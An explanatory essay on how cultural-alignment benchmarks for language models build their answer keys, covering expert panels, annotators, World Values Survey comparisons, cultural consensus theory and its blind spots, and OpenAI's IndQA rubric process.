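# Whose norms does a cultural-alignment benchmark encode?

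## What is a cultural-alignment benchmark, and where does its answer key come from?

A cultural-alignment benchmark scores how well a language model's answers fit the norms, values or practices of a named culture, usually a country. Researchers put a fixed set of questions to the model and compare its replies with an answer key, which consists of reference answers, response distributions or grading criteria meant to represent the culture's own answer. No calculation can establish how a dinner guest in Tehran ought to behave, so the benchmark's makers have to decide whose judgment to use, and every score depends on that decision.

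Most of these tests are recent. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, found 105 datasets for evaluating the cultural awareness of language models: one from 2020, 10 from 2022, 20 from 2023 and 74 from 2024 or later. The datasets most often defined a culture by region, then by language. Religion, ethnicity and social class appeared far less often, mostly as secondary details.

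### Practices, norms and values

Many benchmarks test knowledge of practices, meaning what people in a country eat, wear or celebrate. BLEnD, a dataset of more than 52,000 question-answer pairs on 16 countries, has an item on how people celebrate New Year's Day in Greece. Other benchmarks test judgement of norms, which are a group's shared expectations about what people do or ought to do in a situation. TaarofBench, for instance, consists of role-play scenes in which a model has to recognise when the Persian politeness ritual of taarof is appropriate. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reviews BLEnD and TaarofBench. A third kind of benchmark tests agreement with values, which are general priorities, such as obedience or independence, that people hold across situations. Researchers typically give the model an opinion questionnaire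 designed for people and compare its answers with a population's.

Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, similarly distinguish culture as trivia from culture as perspective. A model can know facts about a culture without answering from its perspective. For example, it may know every public holiday in Jordan and still answer questions about religion and authority the way a Finn would.

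The answer key also depends on how the survey question is worded. Suppose a benchmark asks whether a visitor in an invented country should refuse a host's offer of food before accepting it. An interviewer could ask people what they do ("When a host offers you food, do you usually say no the first time?"), what they think others expect ("Would most people here find it rude to accept at once?") or what they themselves approve of ("Should a guest say no the first time?"). If 70% usually refuse, 80% believe others expect it, and only 40% think a guest should, then many people keep up a custom they would happily drop, because they each believe the others care about it. The first two questions would make "refuse" the correct answer, but the third would not.

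### Where a key comes from

Benchmark makers draw their keys from reference texts, expert panels, crowd annotators or population surveys.

A reference text is any written account of the culture, such as an encyclopaedia, an etiquette guide or a web page. For one dataset in the review by Branco and colleagues, annotators supplied five web addresses to support each answer. For another, CultureSynth-7, software retrieved facts and wrote the question-answer pairs in seven languages. Answer keys of this kind are easy to trace, but Branco and colleagues object that written sources are full of facts nobody regards as part of their culture (their example is that the Portuguese mainly live in buildings of three to seven floors). They add that models have already been trained on the same web pages, which makes it hard to tell a culturally specialised model from any other. In the first evaluation on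 CultureSynth-7, the best model already scored above 75%.

An expert panel is a small group, chosen for its knowledge of a culture, whose members write or approve the answer key. Experts can also shape a benchmark that has no key, such as *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). Three domain experts screened scenarios written by a language model and kept 91, which served as patterns for the rest. The published record gives neither their criteria nor how often they agreed. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action, and a model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side, such as the secular one. The scores can show that one model leans more secular than another, but not that either fits Peru, because no human sample, Peruvian or other, has answered the items.

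Crowd annotators are members of the public, usually recruited online, who are paid to answer or label benchmark items. Each item tends to have very few annotators. CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions on 45 regions, had five annotators per question and required at least four to agree. BLEnD also had five per question.

A population survey asks the same questions of a sample meant to represent all of a country's adults, often a thousand people or more. Researchers usually designed these surveys for social science, not for testing language models. Didenko and colleagues compare fourteen instruments for eliciting values from language models, five of which simply give the model a questionnaire written for people.

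The resulting key takes one of three forms. A single label marks one answer as correct, and the score is the percentage of items on which the model picks it. A response distribution records what share of a population chose each answer, and the score measures how closely the distribution of the model's answers matches it. Grading criteria, used for free text, list what a good reply should contain, and a person or an automated judge (a language model that grades another model's writing) checks for each feature. For example, Korean emails to a superior often open with a remark on the season or the weather, according to Oh and colleagues, and a criterion could award a point for that.

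Benchmark designers choose the form of an answer key separately from its source. Surveys yield a distribution of answers, but Wu and colleagues note that studies using them often keep only the most frequent one. They also classified the 105 datasets by how each computes its scores, and found that 97.1% aim at the dominant pattern within a culture. The other three datasets try to capture variation within a culture.

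### Majority labels and agreement

When several people answer an item but the key has room for only one answer, benchmarks usually use a majority label, which treats the most common answer as correct. A five-to-zero vote and a three-to-two vote then produce the same key, so the final score doesn't reflect how much people disagreed.

To show how far annotators agreed, researchers report an agreement coefficient, a statistic that corrects raw agreement for luck. The best-known is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

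kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance can be large. Suppose two annotators each judge 100 situations and each mark 90 of them "polite". If they marked at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 86, the raw figure looks excellent, but kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Related coefficients, such as Krippendorff's alpha, extend the idea to larger groups and to missing answers. None of these coefficients takes into account who the annotators are, so five students at one university can reach a kappa near 1 and still disagree with most of their country.

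Some authors give an item a correct answer only if annotators agree on it. In MoralChoice, as Didenko and colleagues describe it, the 687 scenarios where annotators largely agreed on the preferred action (90.01%) have correct answers, and the 680 where there was no consensus do not.

This table applies each of the four sources to the example of the guest and the plate of food. Its numbers and people are invented, as is the country.

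| Source | What the makers do | Resulting key | Score for a model that answers "accept at once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | Take the rule from an etiquette guide: "guests decline twice" | Single label: refuse | Wrong |
| Expert panel | Ask three scholars, who say that guests refuse on formal visits and accept among close friends | Grading criteria: the reply must draw this distinction | Partial credit at best |
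| Crowd annotators | Ask five young residents of the capital, who split three to two | Single label: accept (under a four-of-five rule, no item at all) | Right |
| Population survey | Ask 1,200 adults whether a guest should refuse: 40% yes, 45% no, 15% "it depends" | Response distribution | Partial fit, since 55% answered otherwise |

The sources in the table are all correct. The guide records an older custom, the scholars know the conditions attached to it, the annotators describe their own social circle, and the survey counts private opinions. A model that gave the same answer every time would still score badly on one benchmark and well on another.

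### The World Values Survey and its map

Many survey-based keys come from the World Values Survey, the largest and longest-running study of values across countries, run in waves since 1981. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) dates the latest wave to 2017–2022, though interviews in India continued into 2023. Most national samples in that wave include about 1,000 to 4,000 people.

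The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map on which each country is a point. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, that is, from an emphasis on religion, authority and national pride to a looser attachment to all three. The other runs from survival values, with their stress on economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance, participation and quality of life. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map, and they divide evenly between the axes:

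- Traditional to secular-rational: the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and an autonomy index. The index comes from a card of qualities that children might learn at home, and it sets independence and determination against obedience and religious faith.
- Survival to self-expression: happiness, trust in other people, the justifiability of homosexuality, signing petitions, and a post-materialism index. For that index respondents pick two national goals out of four: order, more say in government, lower prices and free speech.

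Several of these items are not strictly about values. Signing a petition is an action, trust is partly a belief about one's neighbours, and happiness is a feeling. Only the items on abortion and homosexuality are plainly about approval. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also notes that some of the survey's questions concern respondents' experience more than their values.

The standard method uses factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, and then averages the resulting scores within each country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, use a simpler version. They take a country's average answer to an item, subtract the average over all respondents and divide by the standard deviation. On the ten-point homosexuality item, the overall average is 3.58 and the standard deviation is 3.21, so a country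 averaging 6.79 would score exactly +1. They flip the sign where necessary, so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive, and average the items for each axis with equal weight. The map is convenient as an answer key because a model's answers can go through the same steps.

Distance on the map represents how much value systems differ, so *Measuring the Machine* reads the map as a field of relations, not a ranking. These distances are not geographic. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that the 2023 version places the Philippines in the Latin America zone.

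### Early studies

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which uses survey answers as its answer key without going through the map. Its 2,556 multiple-choice questions come from the World Values Survey (353) and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes (2,203). For each question, they compared the probabilities that one of Anthropic's models gave to the options with the shares of each country's respondents who chose them. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. A country's similarity to the model is one minus this distance, averaged over the questions.

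With no country named, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far more concentrated on one option than any population's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. When the team asked how someone from a given country would respond, the model's answers moved closer to that country's overall, but were sometimes caricatures. Answering as a Russian, it gave a probability of 73.9% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose. Durmus and colleagues concede in a footnote that national averages hide a great deal of variation within each country, which they treat as an unavoidable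 simplification.

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared them with 107 countries and territories, using the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They asked each model to answer the ten questions as "an average human being" or a similarly described person, and averaged the results over ten such phrasings for every model except GPT-3. All five models landed nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 map units, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

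The team also tried "cultural prompting", telling the model that it was a person born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and Jordan's from 4.10 to 0.36, but raised Finland's from 0.20 to 2.43. Finland's small default distance therefore didn't measure the model's knowledge of the country.

### Where current models fall

The models in those studies are now several generations old, but later studies find the same lean towards self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell in the self-expression half, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 on that axis and GPT-4o at 3.66, although changing only the tone of the prompt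 could shift a model by as much as 2.4 units. Many of the twelve are small or old, but *The Economist* has also scored 25 frontier models on the survey, and most of them fall in the same half. Their positions still vary widely, and the investor Tunguz (2026) interprets the results as showing that choices made in training predict a model's position better than the laboratory it comes from. GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, for example, are very close together on the map.

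Daryani and colleagues asked four recent models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) to estimate how adults in each of 40 countries would answer, rather than to give their own answers. When the prompt named the country, the estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the country's latest surveyed position, on a scale where the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. The models tracked countries' movement over time less well. (These distances can't be compared with those of Tao and colleagues, which are in different units.) A current model can therefore describe Jordanian opinion quite well and still answer like a northern European when asked for its own view. As a result, the same model will appear aligned on a benchmark that asks it to estimate a country's answers but biased on one that asks for its own.

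A model's apparent values also depend on the theory behind the answer key. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts the survey's respondents by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of basic human values instead of the map's two axes. This produces five types, and current models come closest to the rarest, which covers 10.5% of respondents and combines extreme scores on power with high self-direction. That type looks little like the tolerant, participatory profile at the self-expression end of the map. Didenko and colleagues think neither scheme can be translated into the other, and if so, neither result can be used to correct the other.

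## When does a culture have one correct answer?

An answer key makes sense only if the culture has one correct answer to record, and many anthropologists doubt that it does. They describe culture as something people work out between them in particular situations, so the same guest might refuse food at a wedding, accept it at a friend's flat, and argue with a cousin about which was proper. On this view, it hardly matters whether a benchmark's makers ask experts, annotators or survey respondents, because there is no single correct answer for any of them to report.

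The most developed reply, cultural consensus theory, also comes from anthropology. It dates from 1986 and treats the existence of a shared answer as a testable hypothesis. But the test misses some cases that matter a good deal for benchmarks.

### The anthropological objection

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 hand-picked benchmarks and found four conceptions of culture: a stock of facts and traditions, a set of shared attitudes, something people enact in conversation and storytelling, and a source of stereotypes that a model might repeat. Most of the prominent benchmarks test facts or attitudes. Anthropologists have long criticised the idea of culture as shared attitudes, arguing that it makes groups look more uniform and self-contained than they are.

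The 2025 version of the paper includes a table that marks the benchmarks for six faults. Of its 21 entries, 20 are marked for relying on sources dominated by Western, urban and online people, and 16 for treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture. Six are marked for taking aggregated judgements as the right answer, as if people in the culture agreed. One of these is NormAd, which tests whether models can judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries. Six are marked for equating cultures with nations, and only CDEval is marked for both this and aggregated judgements. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't aim for a representative sample, so these counts don't measure how common each fault is in the field. The marking is also lenient in places. For example, NormAd isn't marked for equating cultures with nations, although it covers etiquette country by country.

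AlKhamissi and colleagues object to treating nations as cultures, drawing on the anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson, who argued in 1992 that states are political constructions. Colonial history, migration and changing economies shaped their borders, and people within a border may not share one way of life. Some benchmarks even merge several countries. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE equates the Arabic language with "Middle Eastern culture". AlKhamissi and colleagues would still keep the nation as one layer among several because it is useful for purposes such as regulation.

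Benchmark makers know about many of these problems. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the limitations that researchers had stated in 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. In 40% of the papers, researchers said they covered too few cultures, and in 28% they said their cultural boundaries were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Nationality was used to draw those boundaries in 36% of the papers. Researchers worried in 14% of the papers that they might be collecting stereotypes as knowledge, and in 12% that their data were static even though culture changes. These figures count only the limitations that researchers stated, so the faults themselves are probably more common. For instance, almost every benchmark is a fixed set of questions, whether or not its makers list that as a limitation.

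### When a fact about a culture is a stereotype

Zhou and colleagues' most distinctive argument is about answer keys that researchers extract from text, which consist of statements like "in country X, people widely accept belief Y". They explain what these statements record using indexicality, the linguistic term for how a word or habit points to a social identity. An American who calls a fizzy drink "pop" instead of "soda" gives listeners some evidence of coming from the Midwest. But people also notice the habit and talk about it, and "Midwesterners say pop" becomes folklore that anyone can repeat, even when no Midwesterner is present.

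Most writing about a culture is this kind of folklore. A program that collects it from social media records how the writers see the group, and the writers may be foreigners posting about culture shock. It misses the habits that nobody finds worth mentioning, and it may record claims that are no longer true. People still describe the "authentic" Pittsburgher as hospitable, unpretentious and mad about sport. That image goes back to the immigrant working class of the old industrial city, but many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

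Zhou and colleagues conclude that this method can only collect stereotypes. But they use "stereotype" to mean any association that people talk about, and such an association can be accurate. Many Midwesterners do say "pop", for example. So an answer key extracted from text needs checking against what people do and think, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The argument is weakest against surveys that ask people about themselves, because a woman who reports that she would refuse the food isn't repeating folklore about her country. Even so, a benchmark maker who turns the most common survey answer into "people in X refuse food" has written a sentence with the same form as a stereotype.

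Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest aim, which they call localization. Long before machine translation was any good, software companies adapted their products to other countries by translating only the text each product needed. A designer could treat culture the same way, for example by making sure that an image generator shows the local currency or that a shopping agent doesn't order food the user's religion forbids. The designer then has to name the application and its users. For a health chatbot, it may be more useful to group users by how much they know about medicine than by nationality. This makes the question narrower and easier to answer, but if the users of a Persian messaging app disagree about when to insist on paying, somebody still has to decide what the app should suggest.

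AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that benchmarks should record such disputes and accept several correct answers. But benchmarks would then need a rule for telling a real division from a mistake. If three of five annotators describe a custom one way and two describe it differently, the two may belong to a different tradition, or they may not know the custom. An agreement coefficient such as kappa can't distinguish these cases because it measures only how much the annotators agree.

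### How consensus theory works

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) approached this question as a problem of fieldwork. Anthropologists learn about a culture by questioning local people, called informants, and they usually can't tell in advance which informants are well informed. A public quarrel over Derek Freeman's book disputing Margaret Mead's famous account of Samoa had just drawn attention to this difficulty.

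Their idea is that people who know a subject agree with one another more than people who are guessing. Tennis players will mostly give the same answers to questions about tennis, while the answers of people who have never played will vary more. The anthropologist Boster had found a similar pattern among the Aguaruna. He led informants through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc growing there. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again later, as one would expect if agreement reflects knowledge.

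Romney and colleagues turned the idea into a model with three assumptions. All informants share one answer key, they answer independently of each other, and each informant's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every question. Informant *i* knows the answer with probability D_i, which they call the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. With a competence of 0.7 and five options, an informant would get 0.7 + 0.3/5, or 76%, of the questions right.

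Informants *i* and *j* can give the same answer to a question in three ways:

- Both know it, with probability D_i × D_j.
- One knows it and the other guesses correctly, with probability D_i(1 − D_j)/L + D_j(1 − D_i)/L.
- Both guess and happen to pick the same option, with probability (1 − D_i)(1 − D_j)/L.

Added together, these give the probability of a match:

M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

which rearranges to

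(L × M_ij − 1)/(L − 1) = D_i D_j

The left-hand side is the observed agreement corrected for guessing. This is the formula for kappa with chance agreement set at 1/L. The researcher can calculate it for every pair of informants without knowing the correct answers, and according to the model it equals the product of their two competences.

Three informants are enough to solve the equations. Suppose they answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Informants 1 and 2 match on 78 of them, 1 and 3 on 74, and 2 and 3 on 71. Corrected for guessing, the agreements are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, so:

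D₁D₂ = 0.56, D₁D₃ = 0.48, D₂D₃ = 0.42

Multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives D₁² = 0.64, so the first informant's competence is 0.8. The other two are 0.56/0.8 = 0.7 and 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. With more informants, there are many more equations than unknowns (41 people form 820 pairs), so Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the competences that fit best.

The competences then determine the answer key. On a yes-or-no question, the vote of an informant with competence D has a weight of ln((1 + D)/(1 − D)), which is 2.20, 1.73 and 1.39 for the three informants above. If the first votes yes and the others no, "no" wins by 3.12 to 2.20 and has a probability of about 72% under the model. But a very knowledgeable informant can outvote a majority. Someone with a competence of 0.9 has a weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of two people at 0.5, so their answer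 would be chosen over the one a majority label would record.

### Testing for a shared answer

The model is a reply to the critics because it can fail to fit the data. If everyone draws on the same key, one number per person should account for the whole table of agreements. Factor analysis tests this by breaking the table into successive patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. Under a single shared key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and everyone's competence should be positive. Later researchers settled on a threshold of three to one, which *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), for example, applies to simulated people.

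Romney and colleagues first tested the method on questions with known answers, giving 41 students at a Californian university 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, a ratio of about five. The competences inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the students' actual scores. The inferred answer key was right on 39 questions and wrong on one, because most students believed that an actor named Burton, rather than Kirk Douglas, had starred in *Spartacus*. The method recovered 37 of the 40 answers from just four students, two strong and two weak.

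The more interesting trial used Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan city of about 21,000 people. Weller had asked informants to sort 27 illnesses by whether they were contagious and by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicine. Many writers had assumed that people throughout Latin America shared the hot-cold classification. On contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, and average competence was 0.82. All 24 informants agreed, for instance, that measles is contagious and arthritis isn't. On hot and cold, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. Romney and colleagues checked whether the 12 with positive values might form a separate culture, but those 12 didn't agree with each other either.

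A benchmark with majority labels would have missed this. Thirteen of the 23 informants classed measles as not needing cold medicine, so its answer key would have listed that as the Guatemalan answer, along with answers for the other 26 illnesses. The consensus test indicates that the informants had no shared answer. It therefore addresses the critics' objection about stereotypes quite well, at least where a researcher can ask a group of people the same questions.

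When the test succeeds, a few informants are enough. Romney and colleagues calculated that classifying 95% of yes-or-no questions with at least 99% confidence takes nine informants if their average competence is 0.7, and 23 if it is 0.5. Classifying practically every question with 99.9% confidence takes 16 informants at 0.7 and 12 at 0.8. By comparison, the standard advice for psychological tests was to recruit at least 300 people. These small numbers are the best defence of benchmarks that rely on a handful of annotators, but they hold only if the informants answer independently and share one answer key. To check for a shared key, the same people also have to answer a set of related questions.

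### Two camps can pass as one culture

A country can pass the three-to-one rule even if it is split into two camps that give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. Corrected agreement is 1 between members of the same camp, who always match, and (2 × 0 − 1)/(2 − 1) = −1 between members of different camps, who never do. Assigning each person a single competence, +1 in one camp and −1 in the other, reproduces these values exactly, so the second eigenvalue is zero and the ratio is infinite. Only one camp's negative competences reveal the split, so a researcher who checks the ratio alone will miss it. Romney and colleagues rule out negative competence for this reason.

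Camps that disagree on only some questions are harder to detect. Suppose two camps are equal in size, each is unanimous, and they give the same answer on a share *s* of the questions. Corrected agreement between members of opposite camps is then 2*s* − 1, and the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is *s*/(1 − *s*). If the camps agree on 80 questions out of 100, the ratio is four, all competences are positive at about 0.89, and the country passes both parts of the test, even though it is evenly split on the other 20 questions. If the camps make up 70% and 30% of the country, they can differ on as many as a third of the questions and the country still passes.

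The inferred answer key can then seem far more certain than it should. Suppose 100 informants, each with a competence of 0.89, split 51 to 49 on one of the 20 disputed questions. The vote-weighting formula gives the majority's answer a probability of more than 99%, because it assumes that the question has one correct answer and that the informants respond independently, which makes two extra votes strong evidence. In reality, the informants form two blocs of nearly equal size. The question set as a whole passes the test for consensus because everybody agrees on the easy questions, so the disputed ones are also treated as having one correct answer. Romney and colleagues warn against putting much faith in the inferred answer to any particular question, but benchmarks score models question by question.

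Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, found that the results could also depend on who happened to be in the sample. He had interviewed 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in the present-day Democratic Republic of the Congo, about the foods they avoided. When he ran the consensus analysis on different subsets of the data, for example without the youngest informants or with a different selection of questions, he got significantly different "shared" beliefs. Random samples from a single ethnic group varied almost as much as samples from different groups. He could also fairly easily assemble a subset that failed the test when the other analyses passed it. Aunger acknowledges that researchers don't normally use the method this way. But fieldworkers do end up with one arbitrary sample or another, and so do benchmark makers.

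His objections in principle are closer to those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. He asks whether, if culture means shared belief, a belief becomes cultural when 51% of people hold it, or 75%, or 90%. He also doubts that people need to share beliefs to get along, since each only needs to know what to expect of the other. A host and a guest can complete the ritual of offer and refusal even if they hold opposite opinions of it.

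Consensus theorists have responded to the problem of camps by allowing more than one answer key. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues examine how to tell whether a population has several cultural models, how to describe the differences between them, and how far each person draws on each. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a version of the theory that handles answers on a continuous scale and can estimate several consensus answers within one population. With methods like these, a benchmark could have one key for each camp, but no statistical method can settle which key a model should follow, so the benchmark's makers would have to decide.

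### What competence measures

In this theory, competence means agreeing with the group, even when the group is wrong, as it was when the students said Burton played Spartacus. A shared error can do harm. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* (Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues, 2009) studied beliefs about bleeding after childbirth, which can kill if treatment comes too late, through interviews with 149 people, including lay women and both traditional and skilled birth attendants. The traditional attendants and the lay women broadly agreed on the signs, causes and treatments, with an eigenvalue ratio of 5.9 and an average competence of 0.59. The study raised the concern that such shared beliefs may lead people to overlook the danger and delay seeking care. If a benchmark used this consensus as its answer key, a model would score well for repeating the beliefs and lose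 points for giving sound medical advice.

Moral questions raise the same difficulty. Where nearly everyone approves of beating children, a person who objects has low competence in the local norms, and the theory doesn't address who is right. But the theory suits norms better than facts in one respect. If everyone in a town considers it rude to accept food at once, then it is rude in that town, whereas students who believe Burton starred in *Spartacus* are wrong however many of them agree.

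This only works for questions about something shared. Romney and colleagues limit their model to shared belief systems and say that personal preferences need different models. In the guest example, a question about what most people would find rude is suitable because informants can know more or less about it. A question about what a guest should do is more doubtful, since a low score might reflect dislike of the custom rather than ignorance of it.

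### Applying the theory to language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare language models with respondents to the World Values Survey. They were addressing a difficulty that Durmus and colleagues had acknowledged, which is how to handle disagreement within a country. They chose five countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five with much more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States), and used 146 questions in 12 domains. Ten models answered each question under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country. Most of the prompts asked how someone from the country would respond. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, all of them well behind the current leaders.

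For each country and domain, Pothugunta and Lalor calculated one consensus for the people and another for the models, and compared them in two ways. Their measure of matching is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers round to the same whole number. Their measure of internal agreement is the share of variation that the first factor accounts for, and they subtract the human figure from the models' figure. A positive difference means that the models agree with each other more than the people do. These are the averages for six of the domains:

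| Domain | Matching answers, more diverse countries | Matching answers, less diverse countries | Difference in agreement, more diverse | Difference in agreement, less diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptions of corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.228 | +0.121 |
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.202 | +0.150 |
| Economic values | 28% | 32% | +0.139 | +0.082 |
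| Ethical values and norms | 33.7% | 49.5% | −0.101 | −0.216 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.031 | −0.305 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed with each other more than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and economics, the models agreed with each other on answers that usually differed from people's. On happiness, people in the less diverse countries had a fairly strong consensus, but the models did not. On ethical values, the domain closest to what most cultural-alignment benchmarks try to measure, people also agreed more than the models did, in both the more and the less diverse countries. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between the two groups of countries was statistically significant only for agreement on happiness.

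The inflation finding is plausible and fits Durmus and colleagues' finding that models concentrate on one option. But the design would produce some inflation anyway. The survey's respondents spoke for themselves, while the models mostly predicted what "someone from" the country would answer. Sixty Japanese sociologists asked to predict a typical Japanese answer would probably also agree with each other more than the Japanese public does. The 60 sets of answers also aren't independent, since each model contributed six.

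The happiness domain has a more basic problem, because its questions are about a family's circumstances and there is no shared belief to know. They ask how often in the past year the respondent's family went without enough food, medicine, cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. If most Japanese respondents answer "never", the consensus reflects Japan's wealth, and a respondent who did go hungry gets a low score for cultural competence. The matching measure also favours some domains over others. Corruption questions have four options and science questions have ten, so two consensus answers are more likely to match by chance on corruption.

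Pothugunta and Lalor also added the models' answers to the human data and calculated competence scores for both together. In some domains the models scored higher than the people. They caution that this shows closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. A model can match the typical German answers more closely than most Germans do because its answers reflect fewer individual opinions.

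Consensus tests show even less about a culture when one model plays all the informants. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* applies the theory to panels of four simulated personas per country, who judge 310 scenarios from a dataset called MultiTP. When each of two Qwen models played the personas, all 20 countries passed the three-to-one rule, with median ratios of 23.3 and 22.2. Romney and colleagues got a ratio of about five from real students answering factual questions. Since a single model wrote all four personas' answers, such high ratios are evidence that the model is consistent with itself. The study uses the test only to check that the personas haven't split into unrelated caricatures, which is reasonable, but the result can't show that a country has one shared answer.

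### What the absolute value hides

Pothugunta and Lalor's formula for competence differs from the original in a way that matters for divided countries. They divide the absolute value of each respondent's loading on the first factor by a value near the top of the range, so that scores run from about 0 to 1. The consensus answer is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by these scores.

Their five questions on science make a good test case because two are favourable to science and three are critical. In an invented example, six enthusiasts and four sceptics answer on the survey's scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree).

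| | Science makes life healthier and easier | Science brings opportunities | We rely too much on science, too little on faith | Science breaks down ideas of right and wrong | Science isn't important in my daily life | Loading | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six enthusiasts | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +0.32 | 1 |
| Four sceptics | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −0.32 | 1 |
| Calculated consensus | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | | |

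The two camps have opposite loadings, but dropping the minus sign makes everyone appear fully competent. The weighted average becomes an ordinary average, and the consensus rounds to 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5. Nobody in the country gave any of these answers. A model that gave these middling answers would match the key perfectly, while one that answered exactly like the enthusiasts or the sceptics would match none of it. The measure of internal agreement doesn't detect the split, because the first factor accounts for 100% of the variation, as it would in a country where everyone agreed.

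One innocent reason for dropping the sign is that factor analysis software can return all the loadings as negative when everybody agrees, because the overall direction of a factor is arbitrary. Reversing every sign together solves that problem and keeps any opposition between respondents visible. Real respondents don't divide as neatly as these ten people, and Pothugunta and Lalor don't report how many of theirs had loadings of the minority sign, so it is hard to tell how much the formula affected their results. Anyone who builds an answer key with this method could report the number of minority-sign respondents for each country and domain, and leave the key blank where that number is large.

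## What do expert panels put into the answer key?

Under consensus theory, a handful of informants can represent a culture as long as they answer independently. Members of expert panels usually don't. One member writes a question and its answer, colleagues review both and ask for changes, and the item enters the benchmark when they approve it. People may approve an answer they would not have given themselves, so approvals are weaker evidence of a shared norm than the same number of independent answers. But a panel can write a much more detailed key than a vote produces, with reasons, exceptions and conditions.

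### From first draft to sign-off

The largest recent example is IndQA, a benchmark of Indian culture and languages with 2,278 questions. It covers 12 languages, one of them Hinglish (the everyday mixture of Hindi and English), and 10 domains, from food and sport to law and ethics. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes how 261 experts made it:

1. Partner organisations found experts in each domain who spoke both the relevant language and English at a native level.
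2. The experts drafted difficult questions about their own regions and specialties.
3. OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models and kept only those that most of the models failed.
4. The experts wrote criteria for each question, listing what a good answer should include or avoid, and gave each criterion a number of points according to its importance.
5. They added an ideal answer and an English translation.
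6. Other experts reviewed the item, and corrections continued until sign-off.

An automated judge then checks a model's reply against each criterion. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available.

The weights matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a question asks what a guest in an Indian home should do if she doesn't want the tea she is offered. Its author gives 5 points for noting that the host may take a first refusal as mere politeness, 3 for explaining what the offer means, and 2 for suggesting a tactful way to decline. A reply that meets only the second and third criteria scores 50%. Another expert might accept all three criteria but consider tact most important and swap the 5 and the 2. The same reply would then score 80%.

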